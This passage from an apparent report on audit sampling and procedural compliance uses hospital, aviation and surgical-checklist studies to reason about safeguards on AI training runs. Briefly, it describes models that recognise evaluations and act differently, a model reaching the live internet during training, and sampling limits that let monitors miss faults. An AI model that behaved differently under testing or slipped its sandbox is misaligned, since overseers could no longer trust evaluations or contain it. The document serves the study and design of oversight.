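The Fort Detrick case shows that inspectors can find lapses in routine practice and stop the work before anyone is known to have been hurt. The public accounts don't give a start date for each lapse, so they don't show how quickly the inspectors found it.

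### Working under observation

People often follow a procedure more closely when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it by comparing auditors' observations of hand cleaning with electronic records.

*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the locations of the hospital's auditors. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. Staff had used the same dispensers only 1.07 times an hour the week before, which suggests that the difference did not arise because auditors went to busy places. The rate was still only 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the arrival probably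 caused the increase. Dispenser use inside patient rooms did not change significantly.

These figures count dispenser uses and don't show how often staff failed to clean their hands when they should have. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, also detected the occasions that called for hand cleaning. The electronic system recorded compliance on 70.6% of occasions with a human observer present and 40.3% without one, so the omission rate was about twice as high without an observer (60% against 29%). Some of that difference may have other causes, since the unobserved figure covers the whole day and night and comes from an enhanced version of the system.

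The size of the effect varies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites comparisons of open and covert observation in which the gap ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect was short-lived on inpatient wards and changed with the auditor's location. Occasional ward audits are therefore unlikely to keep compliance high between visits, and their results will overstate the hospital's usual compliance.

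An AI company can partly avoid this bias by auditing past runs. If it has kept the cluster's logs and configurations, an auditor can choose runs from six months ago, when nobody knew that anyone would examine them. An announced audit of next month's runs would give every team time to tidy up, so those runs would be poor evidence of normal practice. The preparation can still be useful, as when Anthropic found its fourth unauthorised-access incident while preparing for METR's investigation.

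A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Redwood Research warns that training a model on staged opportunities to misbehave, or on examples that resemble them, might make it better at noticing evaluations. Auditing configurations avoids this problem because network settings stay the same whether or not the model knows they will be checked.

### How much a sample can show

If a fault affects a share r of cases, the probability that a random sample of n cases includes none of them is (1 − r)^n. Reading 100 random grader inputs, as Redwood Research proposed, would therefore have had a 99.98% chance of catching Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error, which affected 8% of episodes, but only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller one.

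An auditor who finds no faults in a sample of n runs can still calculate an upper bound on the fault rate r. The usual convention is to use the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), so rn is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

| Random samples, all clean | 95% upper bound on fault rate | Chance of having caught a 1% fault | Chance of having caught a 0.01% fault |
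|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor who checks 100 grader inputs and finds no faults still can't rule out a fault rate of almost 3% among all inputs. If the 100 samples were whole training runs, the same bound would allow about 150 faulty runs among 5,000.

Sampling runs is ineffective when even one failure of a safeguard matters. If exactly one run in 5,000 had an open internet connection, an auditor who checked 100 runs at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require checking 4,750 runs, which is almost as much work as checking all 5,000.

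The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty input in the sample. If the auditor notices only one in 20, the chance of catching the 8% fault with 100 samples falls from 99.98% to about 33%.

The samples also have to be independent. Anthropic's larger error was confined to a few kinds of task, so an auditor who read only coding tasks would have missed it however many they read. Suppose that 8% of environments expose the chain of thought, and that the auditor takes 20 inputs from each of five random environments. Inputs from the same environment share the same code, so the 100 inputs amount to only five independent samples, and the chance of catching the fault is 34%. Redwood Research acknowledges that in a company's first audit, before any production model has trained on the environments, the auditor may not have a representative sample to draw from.

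Auditors can improve their chances of catching a fault by sampling more heavily where it would matter most. Redwood Research suggests focusing on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated. If all the affected episodes had fallen within the last 1% of training, a fault in 0.01% of episodes overall would have affected 1% of that stretch. A hundred samples from that stretch would have had a 63% chance of catching the fault, compared with 1% for a hundred samples from all of training.

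The observer effect makes inspectors even less likely to catch skipped steps by watching a sample of work. If staff normally skip a step in a laboratory task 1% of the time, an inspector who watches the task 20 times would have an 18% chance of seeing an omission. If being watched halves the omission rate, as in São Paulo, the chance falls to about 10%.

### Reviewers inside AI companies

No government agency inspects AI companies the way the CDC inspects laboratories, but in late 2026 two companies gave outsiders unusually close access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like employees have. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

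In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's early work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. In November it used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to the research. It also publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, which suggests independence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

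As far as the companies have disclosed, no outside reviewer counts how many training runs had each required safeguard. METR's estimate measures research speed, not compliance, and an investigation of a known incident begins after a safeguard has failed.

Reviewers with METR's access could probably begin to measure how often teams omit safeguards. If Anthropic gave them a complete list of training runs, they could choose 300 at random and check the network settings and grader inputs of each. If they found no omissions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below about 1%. The list would have to come from the cluster's records, since a team that forgot a safeguard might also have forgotten to register the run. The reviewers could publish the rate without revealing how the models were trained, so a company would have little commercial reason to redact it.

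GAO judges an oversight body on its independence, ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and power to enforce. METR may well have more technical expertise than the Select Agent Program, but its embedded assessors can only report what they find, whereas CDC could order USAMRIID to stop work.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance they use to make sure staff carry it out. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed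 that requirement before passing the bill.

The Act does not require anyone to check safeguards on each training run. It could still cover those safeguards indirectly, because a company that promised in its framework to isolate every run from the internet would break the law by leaving one connected. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A developer that accidentally let a grader read the chain of thought would not normally have to report it.

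The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes somewhat closer. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. For the most capable models, signatories agree to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they have followed their own safety framework and identify any instances where they did not.

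That annual assessment could include omissions on individual runs if the company's framework covers them. But the code does not set a sample size or require a count of the runs that complied, so a company that never looked for open connections could truthfully report that it knew of none.

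## Measured compliance in tasks repeated thousands of times

Flight recorders and electronic badge systems, unlike inspectors, monitor every occasion when a step is due, so researchers can calculate how often people skip it. In airlines and hospitals, these omission rates range from under 1% to over 60%, although all the steps are routine.

### The check before takeoff at Bedford

On the evening of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off with the gust lock on. This device holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage a parked aircraft. The pilots should have released it while starting the engines, but they didn't. They then skipped the flight-control check, which would have revealed the mistake because it involves moving each control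 as far as it will go in both directions.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, read the data from the aircraft's recorder. According to its *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the crew had failed to make a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs, so they had made a complete check only three or four times. Both pilots were experienced, and investigators ruled out fatigue, alcohol, drugs and illness as factors.

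The investigators thought drift had probably played a role, since a check that never finds a fault may come to seem unimportant. The two pilots had flown together on every flight in 2014 and for 84.5% of the aircraft's hours in 2013, so both could drift with no third person to object. A contract pilot who had flown with one of them several years earlier remembered him doing a complete check every time. He may have lost the habit later or been more careful in front of a stranger. The NTSB admits that it had little hard evidence about the crew's motives.

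The operator's manual required pilots to complete all checklists, and the owners had threatened in a letter to dismiss anyone who wilfully disregarded procedures. The operator had also passed two outside safety audits, but the second auditor saw no flights because none were scheduled during the visit. The chief pilot, who was responsible for compliance, was one of the two men skipping the check. The aircraft's recorder had stored the evidence, but the operator had no program for analysing it.

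A mechanical interlock should have stopped the takeoff anyway. Gulfstream intended it to limit the throttle levers to 6 degrees of movement while the gust lock was on, but in tests on nine other G-IVs the levers moved three to four times as far. Like the crew, Gulfstream had left a safeguard untested. It had shown that the design met the regulations by reviewing engineering drawings, without a functional test.

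### How common the omission was

After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association, an industry group, worked out how often other crews skipped the check. Its *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. A check counted as complete only if the crew moved every required surface fully in both directions. Crews made a partial check on 15.62% of flights and none on 2.03%, so 17.66% of flights lacked a complete check.

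The flights came from operators with programs for analysing flight data, which only about 1% of business operators had. Those operators are probably more careful than the rest, in which case the true rate was higher. But some of the partial checks may have been attempts at full movement that fell just short, although the analysts allowed for sensor error.

At the average omission rate of 17.66%, a crew would skip the check on about 31 of 175 takeoffs, but the Bedford crew skipped it on about 171. NBAA doesn't give rates for individual crews, but the average could easily combine many crews who almost always do the check with a few who almost never do. An AI company that calculated one omission rate for all its teams could similarly overlook a team that almost never follows the procedure.

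The accident killed seven people and its cause was widely discussed, but it had almost no lasting effect on how often crews did the complete check. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after investigators published their preliminary findings, but by December 2015 it had risen to 2.03%. Some of the fall may have come before the accident, since the rate was 6.29% in January 2013. The rate of partial checks did not change significantly. The share of flights without a complete check was 17.66% up to the release of the final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

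Theories of drift predict that omissions increase after a rule takes effect. The overall rate varied from month to month, between about 13% and 22%, but did not climb steadily over the three years. That doesn't refute the theories, because the rule was old by 2013 and practice could have settled long before at a level that operators tolerated.

### An observer in the cockpit

Flight recorders capture the movement of controls but not whether a pilot looked at a switch before calling it set. The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) used a human observer for this. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedure, however small. He counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38.

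| What the pilots did | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a required callout or made it late | 211 | 6% |
| Omitted a required verification | 113 | 1% |
| Did not monitor the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 13% |
| Set items while reading the checklist, instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 | 2% |
| Answered a checklist item without looking | 43 | 16% |
| Omitted a checklist item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 14% |
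| Started a checklist at a bad time | 31 | 13% |
| Ran a checklist from memory | 17 | 0% |
| Did not start a checklist | 13 | 77% |
| Departed from other procedures, such as configuring systems | 314 | 35% |

Pilots had a great many opportunities to make the fifteen departures per flight. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and pilots could get each one wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman therefore put the rate at probably well under 1% per opportunity. As a rough calculation, if all 60 flights had used that airline's checklists, the 42 omitted or faulty items would give a rate of about 0.4% per challenge or response, or 0.9% counting only the 80 challenges per flight. Both figures fall within the range that Swain and Guttmann estimated for long written procedures in nuclear plants.

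Only 18% of the departures were caught and corrected. Pilots usually noticed when a colleague forgot to start a whole checklist, but they caught only one of the 113 omitted verifications, which leave no visible trace. Captains monitoring a first officer's flying caught 27.9% of the first officer's departures, while first officers monitoring a captain caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or were reluctant to speak up. A junior engineer reviewing a senior colleague's launch configuration at an AI company might be in a similar position.

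The study's main weakness is that it relied on one observer. Nobody could check Berman's judgement, he noticed more procedural and checklist departures in the aircraft he knew best, and the crews knew he was there. The counts are better for comparing broad kinds of departure than for estimating an industry's omission rate.

### Hand cleaning over a shift

Hospital staff clean their hands far less reliably than pilots run checklists. Dai, Milkman and colleagues followed 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals through 13.7 million occasions that called for hand cleaning (*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, 2015). Staff wore radio badges that soap and sanitiser dispensers could read. The system recorded whether each person used a dispenser within a set number of seconds of entering or leaving a patient's room (Infection Control Today, *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward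 end shift*).

Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015) reports averages of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. The fall was steeper when the work was more intense. Compliance was higher after longer breaks between shifts, especially for people who had worked more hours the week before. Tiredness would explain all of these patterns well.

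But workload also varies over a shift. *Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*, by Moore, Arbogast and colleagues, analyzed day and night shifts separately, using 242 million occasions for hand hygiene in ten North American hospitals. The rate of dispenser uses per occasion fell through the day shift, from 50% just before 7 a.m. to 38% at around 5 p.m. The rate rose through the night shift, while the number of occasions dropped from about 150 per unit per hour to about 50 at 3 a.m. Nurses at the end of a night shift are presumably at least as tired as those at the end of a day shift, so workload seems to matter more than hours worked.

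Visitors could explain part of the daily pattern, because this system counted everybody who entered a room and visitors mostly come during the day. In a separate observational study, staff accounted for 83.6% of entries and exits. Weekends don't fit a simple workload explanation either, since they had fewer occasions than weekdays but the compliance rate was no higher.

Staff omitted hand cleaning on 57% of occasions in the first hour of a shift, which neither tiredness nor the day's workload explains. The rise during the shift accounts for only about an eighth of the omissions in the last hour. Part of the baseline may come from the rule itself, because the ten hospitals expected people to clean their hands on entering and leaving a room even if they touched nothing. Moore and colleagues suggest that night staff looking in on sleeping patients may see no need to. Some of the omissions therefore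 carried little risk, but the badge data can't show which.

### When monitoring begins, continues and stops

Badge systems can also show how staff behave when they know they are being recorded individually. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied this in 71 hospital units. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* gives the sample as more than 5,200 caregivers in 42 hospitals, over more than three years.

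Compliance rose substantially when individual monitoring began, but it rose most in units where it was already higher. The benefit grew for almost two years and then slowly shrank. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use was back to its first-month level by the end of the third year. That was still above the level before monitoring, and the researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the whole gain.

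Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting dispenser use. Use there fell to 28.4 times a day, compared with an earlier average of 35, and compliance ended up lower than before monitoring began. Staff may have come to clean their hands because someone was recording it, and lost some of their own reasons for doing so. The units that stopped may also have differed from the others. For example, their managers may have lost interest in hand hygiene, which could lower compliance by itself.

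A much smaller study suggests that the novelty of monitoring affects compliance. *Can electronic monitoring systems improve hand hygiene*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a rehabilitation unit in Toronto that used a monitoring system for three periods, six months apart. Dispenser use rose when the system was in place, declined as monitoring continued, and stopped declining when a new period began.

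### Does repetition cause the erosion?

If repetition alone wore procedures down, steps that people repeat equally often should have similar omission rates. The rates differ more than sixtyfold:

| Step | Omission rate | Expected omissions on 5,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|
| One checklist item in an airline cockpit | roughly 0.4–0.9% | 20–45 |
| Complete flight-control check in a business jet | 17.7% | 883 |
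| "1,000 feet to go" callout in an airline cockpit | about a third | about 1,700 |
| Hand cleaning in the first hour of a shift | about 57% | 2,850 |
| Hand cleaning in the last hour of a shift | about 65% | 3,250 |

The two airline figures are especially informative because they come from the same pilots on the same flights. A pilot has to make the "1,000 feet to go" callout as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. The pilot has only a few seconds to do it, and if they miss that window, an automatic chime sounds and the autopilot normally levels the aircraft anyway. Pilots omitted the callout or made it after the chime about a third of the time. Dismukes and Berman doubt that telling pilots to try harder would help much, and suggest airlines might do better to prevent mistakes in setting the altitude. The callout is badly timed and seems redundant, which explains its omission rate much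 better than repetition does.

One airline's written descent procedure told pilots to set a series of switches from memory and then confirm the important ones with a checklist. Most of them instead set the switches while reading the checklist. The researchers took this as a sign that the procedure might not suit the conditions in which pilots had to use it.

People may break a rule that is burdensome to follow, even if it applies fairly rarely. Most airlines require the crew to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly configured by a set height on its approach. Nine of the observed flights reached their final height limit in this state, and eight landed anyway. The NTSB cites airline data in which crews continued 97% of such approaches. Everyone on board wants to land, and a second attempt takes time and fuel.

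Dismukes and Berman found no significant increase in deviations from procedure on flights that were running late, though only 15 of the 60 flights were late. They still thought that hurrying explained some of the skipped visual checks and combined steps, and a crew can be rushed even on a flight that leaves on time.

Repetition probably causes errors by making a task automatic. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position thousands of times can look straight at it and see what they expect. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 incident reports from US aviation and found 75 that described memory failures. They attributed such failures to the way normal memory handles routine, well-learned tasks rather than to a lack of expertise. The cockpit observations are consistent with this, since pilots in their first year in a position and aircraft type made about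 as many deviations from procedure as the others. By the same comparison, practice did not visibly make pilots worse.

Familiarity between colleagues has mixed effects. The NTSB argued that airlines resist drift partly because they keep pairing pilots who don't know each other and so have to rely on the standard procedure. But in the cockpit study, crews on their first flight together departed from procedure 22.4 times on average, compared with 14.2 for crews who had flown together before. Only eight flights had new pairs, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Both could be right if strangers make more coordination slips while long-standing partners are more likely to abandon a step altogether.

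Repetition makes a step easier to omit, but how often people omit it depends much more on whether it is awkward, takes a lot of time or effort, or seems pointless. None of these studies tracked compliance from the time a rule was introduced, so they can't show how fast compliance declines, or whether it would decline at all for a step that took little time or effort, was well timed and was obviously useful.

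### What applies to launching training runs

The results on tired nurses apply least to training runs. In the study by Moore and colleagues, a hospital room had about seven occasions for hand cleaning every hour, day and night, and a nurse can't postpone a patient to think about the procedure. An engineer works sitting down, launches far fewer jobs, and can usually delay a run by ten minutes. Someone who launches a run at 2 a.m. before a deadline may be careless for the same reasons as a nurse at the end of a hard shift, but a company could avoid much of this carelessness by holding non-urgent launches until morning.

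The findings on expectation and redundancy carry over well to training experiments because they don't depend on bodily effort. An engineer who has seen the network setting closed in hundreds of configuration files may read the next one as closed when it is open. If an automatic monitor normally catches open connections, checking the setting by hand will seem as redundant as the altitude callout, and people will probably do it about as reliably. Stopping an expensive run because of an ambiguous alert is much like abandoning an unstable approach. The researcher faces an immediate loss and an uncertain benefit, so a rule requiring it may not be enough.

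The Bedford crew's habit is perhaps the closest match. Engineers often start a new run by copying the configuration of an old one, so a safeguard missing from the old file will be missing from every copy. Two people who work together for a year and review each other's launches could repeat the same omission many times, as the two pilots did, while the company's average still looked good. Breaking down the omission rate by team and by the file each run was copied from would reveal this.

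Copying can also help a company, because every run launched from a correct template starts with the right setting. The hospital omission rates therefore can't be used to predict the rate for training runs, which could be far lower with a good default or reach 100% with a bad one.

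## Trials of checklists and written sign-offs

The cockpit figures can't show whether introducing a checklist makes people skip fewer steps, because pilots had used checklists for decades before researchers counted the steps they skipped. Surgeons and intensive-care doctors have tried to find out by comparing patients treated before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, with conflicting results. AI companies are now trying a longer kind of sign-off, the written safety argument, which military aviation has used with mixed success.

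### How a checklist is meant to work

The simplest purpose of a checklist is to remind people of steps that are easy to forget, such as giving a patient an antibiotic half an hour before the incision. A checklist also makes people stop while they can still correct a mistake. Reading it aloud gives a junior colleague who has noticed a problem an expected moment to mention it. The World Health Organization (WHO) included introductions by name in its surgical checklist partly in the hope that people who have already spoken once will find it easier to speak again.

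In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the WHO list, describes two ways to use a checklist. With a read-do list, people read each step and then carry it out. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and then stop to check that they have done everything. Read-do suits unfamiliar work, such as an engineer's first launch on a new cluster. Do-confirm is faster for experienced people and lets them catch omissions, but only if they look again at the actual state of the system. An engineer who fills in the launch form while writing the configuration file loses that second check, as do airline pilots who set switches while reading the checklist.

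### Three surgical studies

WHO introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. Teams go through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the 19-item version in eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Manila. They compared more than 7,600 patients treated before or after their hospital adopted the checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

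This was a large effect for a checklist, but the study had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that changed over the same months could have contributed. For example, staff knew that researchers were recording their results. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering over 215,000 procedures. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

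*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a randomised trial of the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups adopt the checklist one after another in random order. Comparing groups that have the checklist with groups still waiting for it helps to separate its effect from a general improvement in care. Complications fell sharply, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

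| Study | Design | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 3.86% → 3.82% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised order, 2 hospitals | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The complication rates vary widely between studies, partly because the researchers counted different things in different ways, so only the changes within each study are informative.

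The Norwegian trial has the best design of the three, but *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, points out that its five surgical specialties were too few for random order to balance the groups. Patients in the checklist group were more likely to have emergency surgery, which would tend to hide a benefit. More worryingly, the researchers excluded 25.6% of the procedures in the checklist phase because teams had not complied with the checklist. Teams may skip a checklist most often when an operation is already going badly, so excluding those procedures could exaggerate the benefit.

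For complications in the whole checklist phase to equal the earlier 19.9%, the excluded operations would have needed a complication rate x of about 44% (from 0.744 × 11.5% + 0.256x = 19.9%), more than twice the rate without the checklist. The exclusion may well have exaggerated the benefit, but probably didn't create all of it. Biased record-keeping is also less of a concern than in a study where researchers judge outcomes themselves, because the trial took its outcomes from hospital databases, as *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains.

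Other studies haven't settled the question. The 2016 review describes a smaller randomised trial of 700 patients in India, in which deaths fell but the total complication rate did not. The same surgical teams treated patients with and without the checklist, so they could have carried habits from one group to the other. A 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covers 13 studies, none of them randomised.

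Haynes and colleagues also measured how often people carried out the steps on the list, which is a more useful result for an AI company. They tracked six basic precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. This is a large improvement, but more than four in ten patients still missed at least one precaution, even with a new checklist and researchers present.

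### What the records say and what the cameras saw

In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, tested how accurate such reports are. They filmed 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen hospital and compared the video with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

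The hospital used a 28-item version that appeared only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticked off the items. Some of the gaps were extreme:

| Item | Seen on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity before anaesthesia | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Discuss whether the patient needs antibiotics | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Introduce the team | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Confirm that the surgical field is sterile | 0 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

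The first row shows the opposite error, since staff confirmed every patient's identity but didn't always tick the box. In 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse had ticked nearly everything in the first phase, and 12 of its 15 items were ticked every time. The nurses seem to have been filling in a form more than recording a conversation.

The video figure probably understates how careful the staff were, because Møller and colleagues credited an item only if somebody said it aloud in the correct phase. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the patient's oxygen sensor but rarely said so. They counted the instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. Silence matters little for a precaution that works through the action itself, such as the oxygen sensor, but it matters more for items meant to make the team talk to each other. The study was also small and covered a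 single operating room.

An American study found a similar gap between recorded and actual compliance. In *Implementing a surgical checklist: more than checking a box* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision checklist. No team completed all 13 items, and teams completed four on average.

An AI company can check its launch forms more cheaply than a hospital can check its checklists, because it can compare the answers with the cluster's logs for a random sample of runs instead of using cameras. If many answers didn't match the logs, that would mean people were ticking boxes without looking.

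### Poor use or a weak effect

Defenders of the surgical checklist blame Ontario's disappointing result on how hospitals introduced it. Møller and colleagues summarise the objections: the hospitals reported their own compliance, most used the WHO list without adapting it, staff received educational material but no formal training, and three months was a short time to judge the effect. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist looks simple but isn't, because it depends on people's behaviour and the culture of the operating room.

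The rival explanation is that the checklist has a much smaller effect than the first study suggested. The two explanations lead to somewhat different predictions, which can be roughly tested against the numbers.

Suppose proper use of the checklist reduces complications by 36%, as in the eight-hospital study, and the benefit is proportional to the share of items completed. If Ontario's teams completed 47% of the items, like the team in Copenhagen, complications should have fallen by about 17%. Urbach and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the odds of a complication runs from a 10% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes a fall that large. Poor use could explain the whole difference between the two studies only if Ontario's teams got less than about 28% of the full benefit.

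This test is crude, because the teams in the eight-hospital study didn't use the checklist perfectly either, and its benefit may disappear if nobody is listening. Still, both explanations are likely to be partly right. The real effect in well-equipped hospitals is probably much smaller than 36%, and careless use reduces it further. For deaths, Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Even a 5% reduction would save many lives across a health system, but the Ontario study was too small to detect one reliably.

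Studies that compare well-run checklists with badly run ones can't easily show whether the checklist itself improves results. Teams that go through the list carefully tend to have better results, but they may also be better teams or have had an easier patient that day.

How much a checklist can help also depends on how often people missed the steps before. If a hospital already gives antibiotics on time to 95% of patients, a reminder can help at most the other 5%. An AI company should therefore measure how often its staff miss steps before it introduces a launch checklist. Otherwise it may add work to thousands of runs to prevent a mistake that its default settings already prevent, or credit the checklist with an improvement that had another cause.

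### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often place a catheter in a large vein to deliver drugs. If bacteria get in along with it, the patient can develop a dangerous bloodstream infection. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported one of the most famous checklist successes in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. In 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (One patient with a catheter for one day counts as one catheter-day.)

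The checklist covered five practices, including washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. But the checklist was only one part of the programme. Each unit kept all the necessary supplies on one cart. Nurses had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Teams regularly received their own infection rates, and a separate programme worked on the units' safety culture. The researchers had no control group and can't say how much each part contributed.

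England tried to repeat this success with the Matching Michigan programme from 2009 to 2011. Units joined in stages, so researchers could see what happened before each group received training. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported in *'Matching Michigan'* that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final rate. But the rate was already falling before units received the training, and it didn't fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care also fell over the same period, which a programme for intensive care units is unlikely to explain.

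English hospitals may already have been improving because of earlier campaigns, or units may have changed their practice as soon as they heard the programme was coming. Either way, a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the training with the whole decline. This weakens the Michigan evidence too, although the fall there was larger and started from a higher rate. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed some of the English units, found that many staff saw the programme as imposed from above and that its influence varied greatly between units.

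Michigan's cart and nurses are at least as relevant to training runs as its checklist. The cart made the correct procedure the convenient one, and the nurses had the authority to enforce it, so enforcement didn't depend on the busy doctor. A company that copied only the checklist would leave out two parts of the programme that may have produced most of its effect.

### OpenAI's safety arguments for training runs

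A safety case is a longer kind of sign-off. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Somebody has to state a claim, such as "the model can't reach the internet during training", and support it with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting out the reasoning this way helps developers and outsiders find its weak points, which a completed checklist doesn't do.

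OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier RL runs on September 28, 2026, eight days after one of its models reached the live internet during training. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The required documentation covers the training, the sandbox, and the monitoring. For the training, the team has to look for flawed environments and for signs that the model recognises tests. For the sandbox, it has to keep attacking its own defences to find weaknesses, and store records of the model's activity that nobody can alter. For the monitoring, it has to set a deadline for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

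A colleague writes a dissenting report, which must include an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run, include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice president of research. The senior leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if a newly discovered vulnerability undermines the case.

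OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so there is no record yet of how well they work. The automatic pause would probably not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert within minutes.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. This danger had been in the design for decades.

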